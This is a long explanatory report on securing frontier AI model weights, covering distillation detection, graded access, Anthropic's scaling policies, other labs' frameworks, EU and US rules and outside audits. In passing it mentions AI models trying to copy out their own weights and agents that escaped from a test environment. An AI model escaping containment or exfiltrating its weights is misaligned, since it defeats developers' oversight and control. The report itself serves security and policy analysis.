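Even an accurate detector will flag many honest customers if distillers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000 would flag 4,500 distillers and about 10,000 honest customers. More than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has the same problem.

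Customers who lose their accounts know it and can complain, but those who are secretly given worse answers may rely on them without knowing there is anything to appeal. I therefore think developers should make secret changes only when several independent kinds of evidence support them, which is stricter than the agencies' advice to use them on suspicion.

Researchers are especially likely to trigger a false alarm. A researcher measuring a model's abilities sends thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill and saves every answer, which is almost exactly what a distiller does. If the developer quietly switched the researcher to a weaker model, the researcher would publish a result about the wrong model. Developers could prevent this by registering researchers in advance, but small or foreign groups may find it hard to prove who they are, and critics of a company may not want to ask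 it for permission.

Linking accounts and recognising repeated prompts also reduces customers' privacy, because the developer has to examine what they write and usually keep it for a while. Anthropic's September report included details from relayed conversations, such as a Kimi user's question about a person whom cameras had followed around Chengdu. The user did not know that Anthropic would receive it.

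Some businesses insist that an AI company store none of their data. Anthropic has introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for these customers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes it as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Software can check a request as it passes through without storing it. Without stored conversations, a developer would find it harder to recognise a misuse campaign that builds up over weeks, though it could keep less revealing records, such as the number and timing of requests.

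### Giving different users different access

A developer can avoid some of these problems with graded access. The public gets a version of the model that refuses the riskiest requests, and people who have proved who they are and why they need more get a less restricted version.

OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed in its highest risk class for cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax the cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Project Glasswing was stricter, because customers outside the chosen organisations could not use Mythos at all.

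With graded access, the developer has fewer powerful accounts to watch and can check their owners more thoroughly. But graded access also excludes many people who have good reasons to want the restricted functions. The maintainer of a small but widely used program may need help finding flaws as much as a large company does, but would be less likely to be invited. In July, safeguards similarly hindered an investigation by Hugging Face's security staff.

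Expanding the invited group helps more defenders, but it also gives intruders more logins to target, each more useful to them than an ordinary customer's. Developers could require a physical security key for every session, limit each login to the systems its owner is allowed to test, and apply the same rules to contractors who can reach the model.

### After the developer finds out

In a case like the Mythos case, the developer can cancel the login, close the entry point and search its logs for related accounts. If it has kept the conversations, it can also learn what the intruders wanted. For example, if the forum members had searched for flaws in a particular browser, Anthropic could have warned the browser's maker.

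All of this depends on the developer noticing in time. Anthropic says it discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, early enough to interrupt the copying. At Alibaba's average rate, each week of delay would have let through about 11 million more exchanges. A monitor that searched only for cyberattacks would not have flagged the Mythos group's simple websites, so monitoring also has to check whether the person making a request should have access.

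None of this works against stolen weights, because the thief's requests never reach the developer's servers. The developer can still investigate how the thief got in and warn likely victims about the capabilities it found in testing.

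## How do developers decide how much security a model needs?

A developer can do little after a model is stolen, so it has to decide beforehand how well to guard each one. Frontier developers base this decision on test results. They define levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and promise more protection for a model that reaches one.

Anthropic (2026) describes these promises as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model can help people make biological weapons, the company introduces stricter measures against misuse and against theft of the weights. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund that the research organisation GovAI published in early 2026.

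It is hard to determine whether a model is capable enough to need stronger security. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly. Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that it was high. The company also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

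A security policy needs a rule for cases where tests don't settle whether a model is dangerous. If a company adds protection only after a test proves the danger, the model stays weakly guarded while the company is unsure. Adding protection whenever the danger can't be ruled out avoids this but costs more money. Anthropic used this more cautious rule in 2025, and OpenAI took a similar approach in 2026.

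### The cost of testing late

Even a cautious rule can take effect too late. Suppose a model becomes worth stealing in January, while it is still in training. Staff start using it in February, testers report in May, and the developer tightens security at the start of June, just before release. By then, the weights have gone five months without the protection they needed.

Suppose also that the chance of theft is 2% a month under the old security and 0.5% under the new (both figures are invented). If the developer had upgraded in January, the chance of theft during the year would have been 1 − 0.995¹², or about 6%. With the upgrade in June, it is 1 − (0.98⁵ × 0.995⁷), or about 13%. About three-quarters of that risk falls in the five months before the upgrade.

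A developer can avoid the gap only by starting early, based on a forecast. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic published a list of the security controls it planned for its next level, and it activated that level seven months later.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 standard

Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its models ran under ASL-2 until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3. A model required ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

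*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections to suffice, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to protect its next most advanced model more strongly, whether or not tests had shown the need. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 required ASL-3 but could not rule it out, and it kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring.

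Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, showed smaller gains and stayed under ASL-2. The company therefore protected two models of the same generation at different levels, which is how the if-then rule saves money.

ASL-3 combines safeguards for the product with protection for the model's weights. The product safeguards are mainly filters that check what users type and what the model answers, and at first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's experts thought a model would help a weapon-maker mostly through long, repeated exchanges, which the filters are designed to interrupt. Someone who stole the weights could have those exchanges without the filters.

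#### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

ASL-3 is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected" against politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and some of its own employees. It also covers state programmes that attack many targets with general methods. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with comparable resources that could build new attacks from zero-days.

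Anthropic justified the exclusions by saying that testing should confirm that the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous. This is reasonable for the weapons threshold, because a state with a weapons programme already employs experts who know more than a science graduate. But a threshold based on one kind of harm can leave out attackers who want the model for another, such as a state that wants to speed up its own AI research. A state could also pass the stolen model to a group that lacks expertise.

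#### The main controls

Anthropic added more than 100 controls for ASL-3. It considered most of them good practice borrowed from other security-conscious companies, but described one, the outbound limits, as more experimental.

- **Outbound limits.** Anthropic's first version was preliminary, and the company expected to lower the limits over time. Setting them had already forced it to find out what data was leaving and why.
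- **Two-person approval.** An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically.
- **Approved software only.** Company devices block programs that are not on an approved list.
- **Reviewed code changes.** Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and sensitive parts of the code need extra reviews. Claude helps to review routine changes.

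Using Claude this way speeds up the work, but it also gives a model a small part in protecting the systems that hold models. Anthropic said it relied on Claude for this especially with less sensitive files.

About 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked in security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range anticipated in the standard. Outside partners that host the models had to adopt equivalent controls.

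#### The insiders Anthropic left out

On 14 May 2025, about a week before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

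A "sophisticated" insider here means one who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with no spying skills would qualify. After the change, the standard still covers "basic" insiders, who have no such access, but no longer covers the employees best placed to steal a model.

Anthropic called the revision minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research publicly criticised the company for weakening the requirement days before announcing that it had met it. The timing does make the announcement less impressive, because a company that can edit its standard just before the deadline can always meet it. Anthropic stopped claiming that its defences would be enough against the insiders it excluded from the standard, but the two-person rule still gives some protection against them.

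### What changed in February 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic had a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if security fell behind. But the commitment allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent protections.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this arrangement. It mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

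| Type of promise | What it covers in security | How far it binds Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Company commitment** | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and report on risks every three to six months | Applies whatever competitors do |
| **Public goal** | Research into far stronger security, and central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for signs of attack or insider misconduct | Anthropic grades its own progress and may change the goals |
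| **Industry recommendation** | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that greatly help expert teams make new biological weapons, or that dramatically speed up AI research | No commitment to follow it alone |
| **Conditional commitment** | Delay development if necessary when Anthropic has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong protections and it does not | Applies only with strong evidence about competitors |

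The industry recommendation for research-accelerating models is much stricter than ASL-3. It calls for protection against attackers from top-tier states and against insiders up to the chief executive. Anthropic would relax it in one respect, by not requiring developers under a credible common safety regime to guard against theft by one another.

#### How Anthropic used RAND's finding on SL5

To show why a company could not promise the highest protections alone, Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 judgement that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

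RAND's finding about SL5 supports a narrower conclusion than Anthropic drew from it. A company cannot honestly promise SL5 by itself, but Anthropic's own recommendations call for SL4, which Williams and Freund say corresponds to the old policy's ASL-4 security standard. Judging the commitment Anthropic gave up requires knowing whether one company could reach SL4 and how much doing so would hinder its research, and RAND's finding does not answer either question.

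#### The argument over the pause

The old rule also created a bad incentive. If declaring a threshold reached would force a company to pause or spend heavily, its leaders had a reason to find that the model was still just below it. Williams and Freund cite this as one argument for the rewrite. The same incentive exists under every if-then policy in which the company judges its own tests.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old system as a binary trigger. It quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would break. But they expect the change to make Anthropic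 more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises and skip the extra reporting.

The blogger thezvi is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argues that Anthropic should try very hard to do at least what it says should be required of everyone, particularly while it is ahead.

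His objection is strongest for security, because a company that guards its weights better also protects its own investment, while one that pauses a product loses customers to its rivals. Security is still costly, so the competitive argument for leaving SL4 to the industry has some merit, but it is weaker than the argument against pausing unilaterally.

The public goals have had some effect. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its security research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also records that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before the deadline. That goal concerned safeguards, and Anthropic itself decided that it had met the goal.

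### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, redefines the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and keeps SL4 as a recommendation.

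A model can meet the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. A developer progressing at double speed would make two years of that progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

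*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain.

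Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, an outside organisation that had seen the unredacted version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that it was 1.97. In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold, and the measurements are probably not precise enough to tell the two apart. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

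The allowance for expectations partly addresses the timing problem. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened, so waiting for measurements would have meant protecting models late. However, outsiders cannot check the forecasts, because Anthropic redacted some of them and did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects in the filing.

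Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security at this threshold, but its own plan commits it only to better records, outside review of its risk reports and research into stronger security. A company can therefore declare that it has met a threshold without having to reach the security level it thinks the threshold requires. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications. Its actual security may be better than its policy requires.

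The conditional commitments probably do not fill the gap. Anthropic is required to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or strong evidence that all such competitors are well protected. It will rarely have that evidence, because companies keep their unreleased models and their defences secret.

### How other companies' policies compare

The table compares Anthropic's approach with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The dates matter because companies often revise these policies; Anthropic, for example, had five versions in less than five months.

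| Policy | Trigger for more security | Attacker or standard named | If protection is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, 2026 | Abilities in chemical and biological weapons or AI research | ASL-3, with SL4 as a recommendation | Delay in some competitive situations |
| **OpenAI**, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own "High" standard | No release at "High", no further development at "Critical" |
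| **Google DeepMind**, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels", set separately for each danger | RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, as recommendations | No fixed consequence |
| **Meta**, February 2025 | Ability to enable, or greatly help with, a catastrophic attack | Hacking and exfiltration in general | No release at "High", no further development at "Critical" |
| **xAI**, August 2025 | No capability threshold for security | A motivated attacker without state backing | No fixed consequence |

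Google DeepMind's recommendations are the easiest for an outsider to interpret because they use RAND's security levels. OpenAI and Meta made firmer promises to stop until protection is adequate, but a company that writes its own standard can also decide what counts as adequate, and the promise is only as strict as that definition.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI did not specify what security a "Critical" model would need, but it committed to halting further development of any such model until it did. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. In September it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

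This was a better sequence than a single test before release. Doubt was enough for OpenAI to act, and the new requirements applied to its own staff while the model was unreleased. But by then Astra's weights already existed, and the work OpenAI paused had been going on under weaker controls.

The case is also poor evidence that the written policy worked by itself, because the Hugging Face breach had already given OpenAI another reason to tighten security. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how strictly it would have applied the rule if the breach had not happened.

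### Estimates of the security companies have reached

Policies describe what companies intend to do, and outside assessments of these policies are a poor guide to actual security. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. No company received half of the available points. The scores measure how completely a company has described its approach, so a company could score high or low regardless of how good its security is.

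Estimates on RAND's scale are more relevant to readers, but rougher. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, gave its fictional leading developer security of about SL2 for that year. This was a judgement about what such a company would typically have, not the result of an inspection.

Anthropic's own description of ASL-3 suggests a similar or slightly higher estimate for mid-2025, somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Anthropic used approval by a second person, which RAND introduces at SL3. But RAND intends SL3 to stop insiders, and ASL-3 did not cover the insiders with the best access. Anthropic's outbound limits were also still preliminary. The company was clearly short of SL4, because ASL-3 leaves out targeted state attacks. Anthropic has since done more work on security, so this estimate could well be too low for late 2026.

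The companies' secrecy limits all such estimates. Anthropic described its planned controls only in general terms to avoid helping attackers. It may also remove trade secrets, private information and anything that the law or a contract forbids it to publish from its risk reports. It told METR that it made its redactions about AI research to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

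Some of this secrecy is justified, because an attacker would benefit from knowing the exact outbound limit, the names of the people who can approve access, or which alarms often fail. Publishing the general level of protection, the number of people who can copy the weights, and the date of the last outside test would help an attacker much less, and it would let customers and governments compare developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does include a section on model weight security, as part of its account of how the company contains its own models.

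## What do governments require, and who checks?

Companies can decide how much of their security to describe in a risk report, but the law requires some security measures. Article 55(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and for those models' physical infrastructure. Models with systemic risk are roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models in ability and could cause large-scale harm.

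The Act leaves open what "adequate" means. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies have to show this in some other way.

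### The attackers and measures in the European code

Each signatory first sets a "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers its defences should stop. The goal has to include outside attackers who do not work for a state. The code's description of them closely matches RAND's description of criminal groups at OC3, except that it gives the budget in euros. The code covers states only under the phrase "other expected threat actors", so each company decides whether to defend against them, taking into account what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later.

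The Security Goal under the code must also cover insiders, including senior managers, senior researchers, spies who get hired, and AI models that try to copy out their own weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes the employees with the best access to weights, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement. But Anthropic may have set a broader Security Goal under the code than in its own policy.

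The code then lists measures for reaching the goal. These are the main ones for weights:

| Objective | Measure in the code | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Account for every copy** | An internal register of all devices and places that hold weights | How to keep it accurate |
| **Protect stored weights** | Encryption of at least 256 bits, with the keys in a security chip | Where encryption is appropriate |
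| **Protect weights in use** | Confidential computing | Whether it is appropriate |
| **Make copying harder** | Reviewed software interfaces and limits on output | How low to set the limits |
| **Reduce the risk from staff** | Background checks, training, and fewer people with direct access | How many people keep that access |
| **Prevent sabotage** | Checks of the training data for tampering | How to search for it |

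A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as its models become more capable. The list comes closest to RAND's SL2, but it includes parts of SL3 and one element of SL4, confidential computing. A signatory could implement the whole list and still fall short of SL3, because the list omits the approval by several people that RAND calls for at that level.

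The code is stricter about testing models than about testing the defences around them. Signatories must normally have independent outsiders evaluate a model's risks, and the code lists at least 20 working days as appropriate for most of these evaluations. Signatories need independent outside reviews of their security only if they judge their own expertise to be inadequate. They must also run frequent attack exercises "as appropriate", but can use their own staff.

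The code requires a company to protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. However, the code does not specify how to compare two models when one is weaker in general but better at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software.

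Signatories also have to report serious breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They have five days to send a first report after learning that their model was involved. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code's definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, so a company can't wait for proof that somebody copied them.

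### The gap before release

It is uncertain whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the legal commentator Zhang Ying notes that the Act's definitions exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and that the duties fall on "providers", meaning companies that place a model on the EU market. A developer could therefore argue that Article 55 does not apply to a model that it trained and uses only internally. One example is the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release.

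Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab48 reports. The code supports this reading for its signatories, who promise to protect a model throughout its life and to continue developing or using it only while the risks are acceptable. They must also consider versions with few or no safeguards, even if customers never see them. But the code is voluntary, so it cannot extend the Act for companies that did not sign.

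The regulator also learns about a new model late. Signatories must report a model's Security Goal and protections to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, and the office can allow up to 15 more working days for the full report. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces some of the Act's weaknesses to an assumption that regulators can draw a clear boundary around a system when it is deployed, and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. This assumption doesn't suit security well, because a model's weights exist and change long before deployment.

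### How the Commission enforces the rules

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Companies whose models pose systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

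Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests from the Commission. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The other, about security, outside testing and monitoring, went to developers the Commission has not identified, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the most advanced models. News stories that mention more than 30 companies, such as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), therefore probably overstate how many had to explain their security. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies and had not announced any breach of the rules.

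A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, demand corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

To test the defences around a model, the Commission would need to examine the developer's networks, buildings and staff procedures, not just evaluate the model. Mondaq mentions inspections of premises only for certain AI systems, not for general-purpose models, so the Commission may have to judge the security of weights largely from documents.

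The AI Office also has few people to read developers' replies. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, which includes much more than security (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers, as Mätzler notes. The reporting tool may prove more useful for security than the adviser, because an employee can tell the regulator that the register of copies is out of date when a developer's well-written reply would not reveal it.

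The code also makes companies check themselves. Signatories have to assign responsibility for managing risks, for monitoring that work and for assuring the board that it is adequate. Larger companies can meet this requirement by, among other things, giving the monitoring to an executive who doesn't run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that this part of the code most needed clarification, so it analyses the requirements and adds a checklist. Separating the roles should help when security delays a launch, but everyone involved still works for the same company.

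### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework, although the public can see what it commits to.

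SB 53 applies before release. The framework has to cover unreleased weights and catastrophic risks from internal use, and developers normally send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months. Zhang adds that computing power used for later retraining counts in determining whether a model is large enough for the law to cover.

Its rules on reporting theft are much narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the developer would probably not have to report the theft under this provision, while a signatory of the European code would have to report it within five days.

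New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's law, including its coverage of unreleased weights, but shortens the general deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, goes further on outside checks. Huxiu reports that it explicitly regulates both the development and deployment of models, and that state legislation now includes annual third-party audits. Zhang cautions that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin at deployment. Before deployment, the laws affect developers mostly indirectly, through audits and assessments of internal use.

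A company can write one safety framework to serve both the European code and SB 53, although each law has its own deadlines and definitions. METR (2025) published a template for such a framework that marks which parts derive from the code and which from SB 53.

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). All three can operate before a model is released, so an auditor could examine how a company guards the model during that time. But the accord has no legal force, and a company would face no penalty under it for leaving the security of its model weights out of the audit.

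The British government has published only voluntary guidance on this point. Its January 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI advises developers to track their models and secure the environments where they build them, including before release.

### Four ways for an outsider to check

An outsider checking whether a developer's security works has to avoid weakening it. The table compares the usual methods of checking.

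| Method | What the outsider does | What a good result shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidential audit** | Inspects systems and records and questions staff | The company followed its own rules in the cases examined | The rules may be too weak, or the auditor may have missed rare exceptions |
| **Attack exercise** | Tries to reach the weights | This team failed with this much time and money | A stronger team might succeed, or use a method that the exercise excluded |
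| **Certificate** | Compares the company's practices with a general standard | The company manages security in an orderly way | The standard may not deal with model weights, or the certificate may cover only part of the company |
| **Published summary** | Reads what the company claims and compares it with other evidence | The company is willing to make the claim in public | The claim may be vague or false |

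Auditors usually have to work from samples. Suppose a company grants access to its weights thousands of times a year, and an auditor examines 60 of these cases at random. If 5% of all cases lacked proper approval, the chance that the sample would include none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If only 1% lacked approval, that chance rises to about 55%. An audit is therefore good at detecting a rule that staff often break, but it can easily miss a single case of improper access, even one that led to a theft.

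A successful attack exercise proves that a route to the weights exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that there is none. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that the defences contain a serious weakness, and a hired team would find such a weakness 60% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a serious weakness falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%, so one clean result should not be very reassuring.

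How much a company can learn also depends on how capable the team is. By RAND's figures, imitating a state's routine operation (OC4) would cost about ten times as much as imitating a criminal group. Even with that budget, a private team couldn't legally intercept communications or threaten someone's family. Any report of the result should therefore list which attackers the team imitated and which methods it was not allowed to use.

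Outsiders can check a company's security without taking away anything dangerous. An attack team can try to steal a dummy file the same size as the model's weights. Auditors can read records on the company's premises and leave their notes there. The company can fix whatever either group finds before anyone else is told, and the regulator can learn how severe each flaw was and when it was fixed without learning how to exploit it.

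### Publishing or keeping quiet

The main argument for disclosure is that customers and governments otherwise have to take a company's word for its security. If nobody can compare developers, a company gets little credit for spending heavily to guard its weights and loses no customers if it spends almost nothing. Disclosure also helps other defenders. When OpenAI and Hugging Face explained how agents had escaped from a test, any developer with a similar package service could check its own.

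But a detailed description saves an attacker work. Security specialists usually advise designers to assume that the attacker knows how the system works, so that only the keys have to stay secret. That is sound advice, but a real network also contains mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, and a detailed description makes them easier to find. Secrecy probably helps most against criminals, since a state that has placed an agent inside the company may already have this information.

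Under the rules so far, AI developers tell regulators more than they tell the public. Under the European code, the AI Office gets the full report, with redactions only where national security laws require them. The public gets a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the company can leave out details that would weaken its protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. SB 53 likewise allows redactions to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity.

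Under this compromise, the AI Office will hold descriptions of several leading developers' defences in one place, so an intelligence service could learn more by breaking in there than by attacking any one developer. The office could reduce this danger by reading the most sensitive parts on the companies' own premises.

Companies could fairly safely publish their general level of protection. Once they have fixed the problems found in an attack exercise, they could also fairly safely publish its results, including which attackers the outside team imitated and whether it got in.

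Outsiders also have their own interests. A company normally chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be hired again. A firm that sells security services gains from finding problems it can offer to fix, and from rules that make its services compulsory. The European code defines an independent outsider as someone with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A firm that earns half its income from one developer would have trouble meeting that definition. The code also calls for outside security reviewers to keep control over publishing their findings, within the limits of confidentiality. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee that all developers share.

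### What experts put first in 2026

The question of commercial interest also affects one of the few attempts to rank what AI security needs most. For their 2026 study, Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts. They held interviews, then a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the proposals. Seven more experts judged how difficult each would be to carry out. The researchers used these scores to rank the proposals by importance and by cost-effectiveness, which compares importance with the effort required and the amount of work already under way.

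| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states | A public collection of security guidance and tools |
| **2** | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-level attack exercises |
| **3** | Rules for what AI agents may do in outside systems | Plans for responding to incidents |

Only two proposals made the top ten in both rankings: sharing information, which came sixth for cost-effectiveness, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. Deterrence did not make the second list. The experts seem to have thought that the most valuable measures are mostly difficult ones that depend on governments.

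Three of the study's authors work for Irregular, including two co-founders who own shares in it. The company's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop. Irregular could profit from the proposal on attack exercises, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and from the auditing protocols, which ranked seventh for importance. Another author co-founded a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. The authors disclose all this, and RAND had independent reviewers look specifically for bias in the methods and recommendations.

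These interests give little reason to doubt the ranking of deterrence and information sharing as the two most important items, because neither is an obvious source of income for Irregular. A better reason for caution is that 14 people produced the importance scores, and a different 14 might have ordered the list differently. Also, the workshop decided only the ranking, and individual specialists wrote the detailed proposals afterwards, largely from their own knowledge.

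### Deterrence, warnings and staff checks

A company can make its model's weights harder to steal, but it can't impose sanctions on a country that orders the theft. Gekker and colleagues argue that the United States has never made clear what it would do if a state stole them, so an attacker may expect very little response. They propose a detailed, mostly secret plan for the government's own use and a shorter public warning that mentions consequences such as economic sanctions. They also note that no government office is currently responsible for producing such a plan.

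Deterrence depends on identifying the attacker. According to Gekker and colleagues, the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyberattacks but has more trouble proving its conclusions in public, which lets the accused state deny them. A victim that never notices its model was stolen also cannot ask anyone to retaliate. A threat of sanctions would therefore work best alongside monitoring that is likely to detect theft.

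Governments can also supply warnings. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is recruiting at a particular company or using a software flaw the maker hasn't discovered. Many of the experts in the study reported that states were actively targeting American AI, but a single developer knows only about the attacks it detects against itself. To receive classified warnings, a company needs staff with security clearances and a suitable place to read them. Even then, the agency may hold back details to protect its source, leaving the company to act on an instruction it can't fully check.

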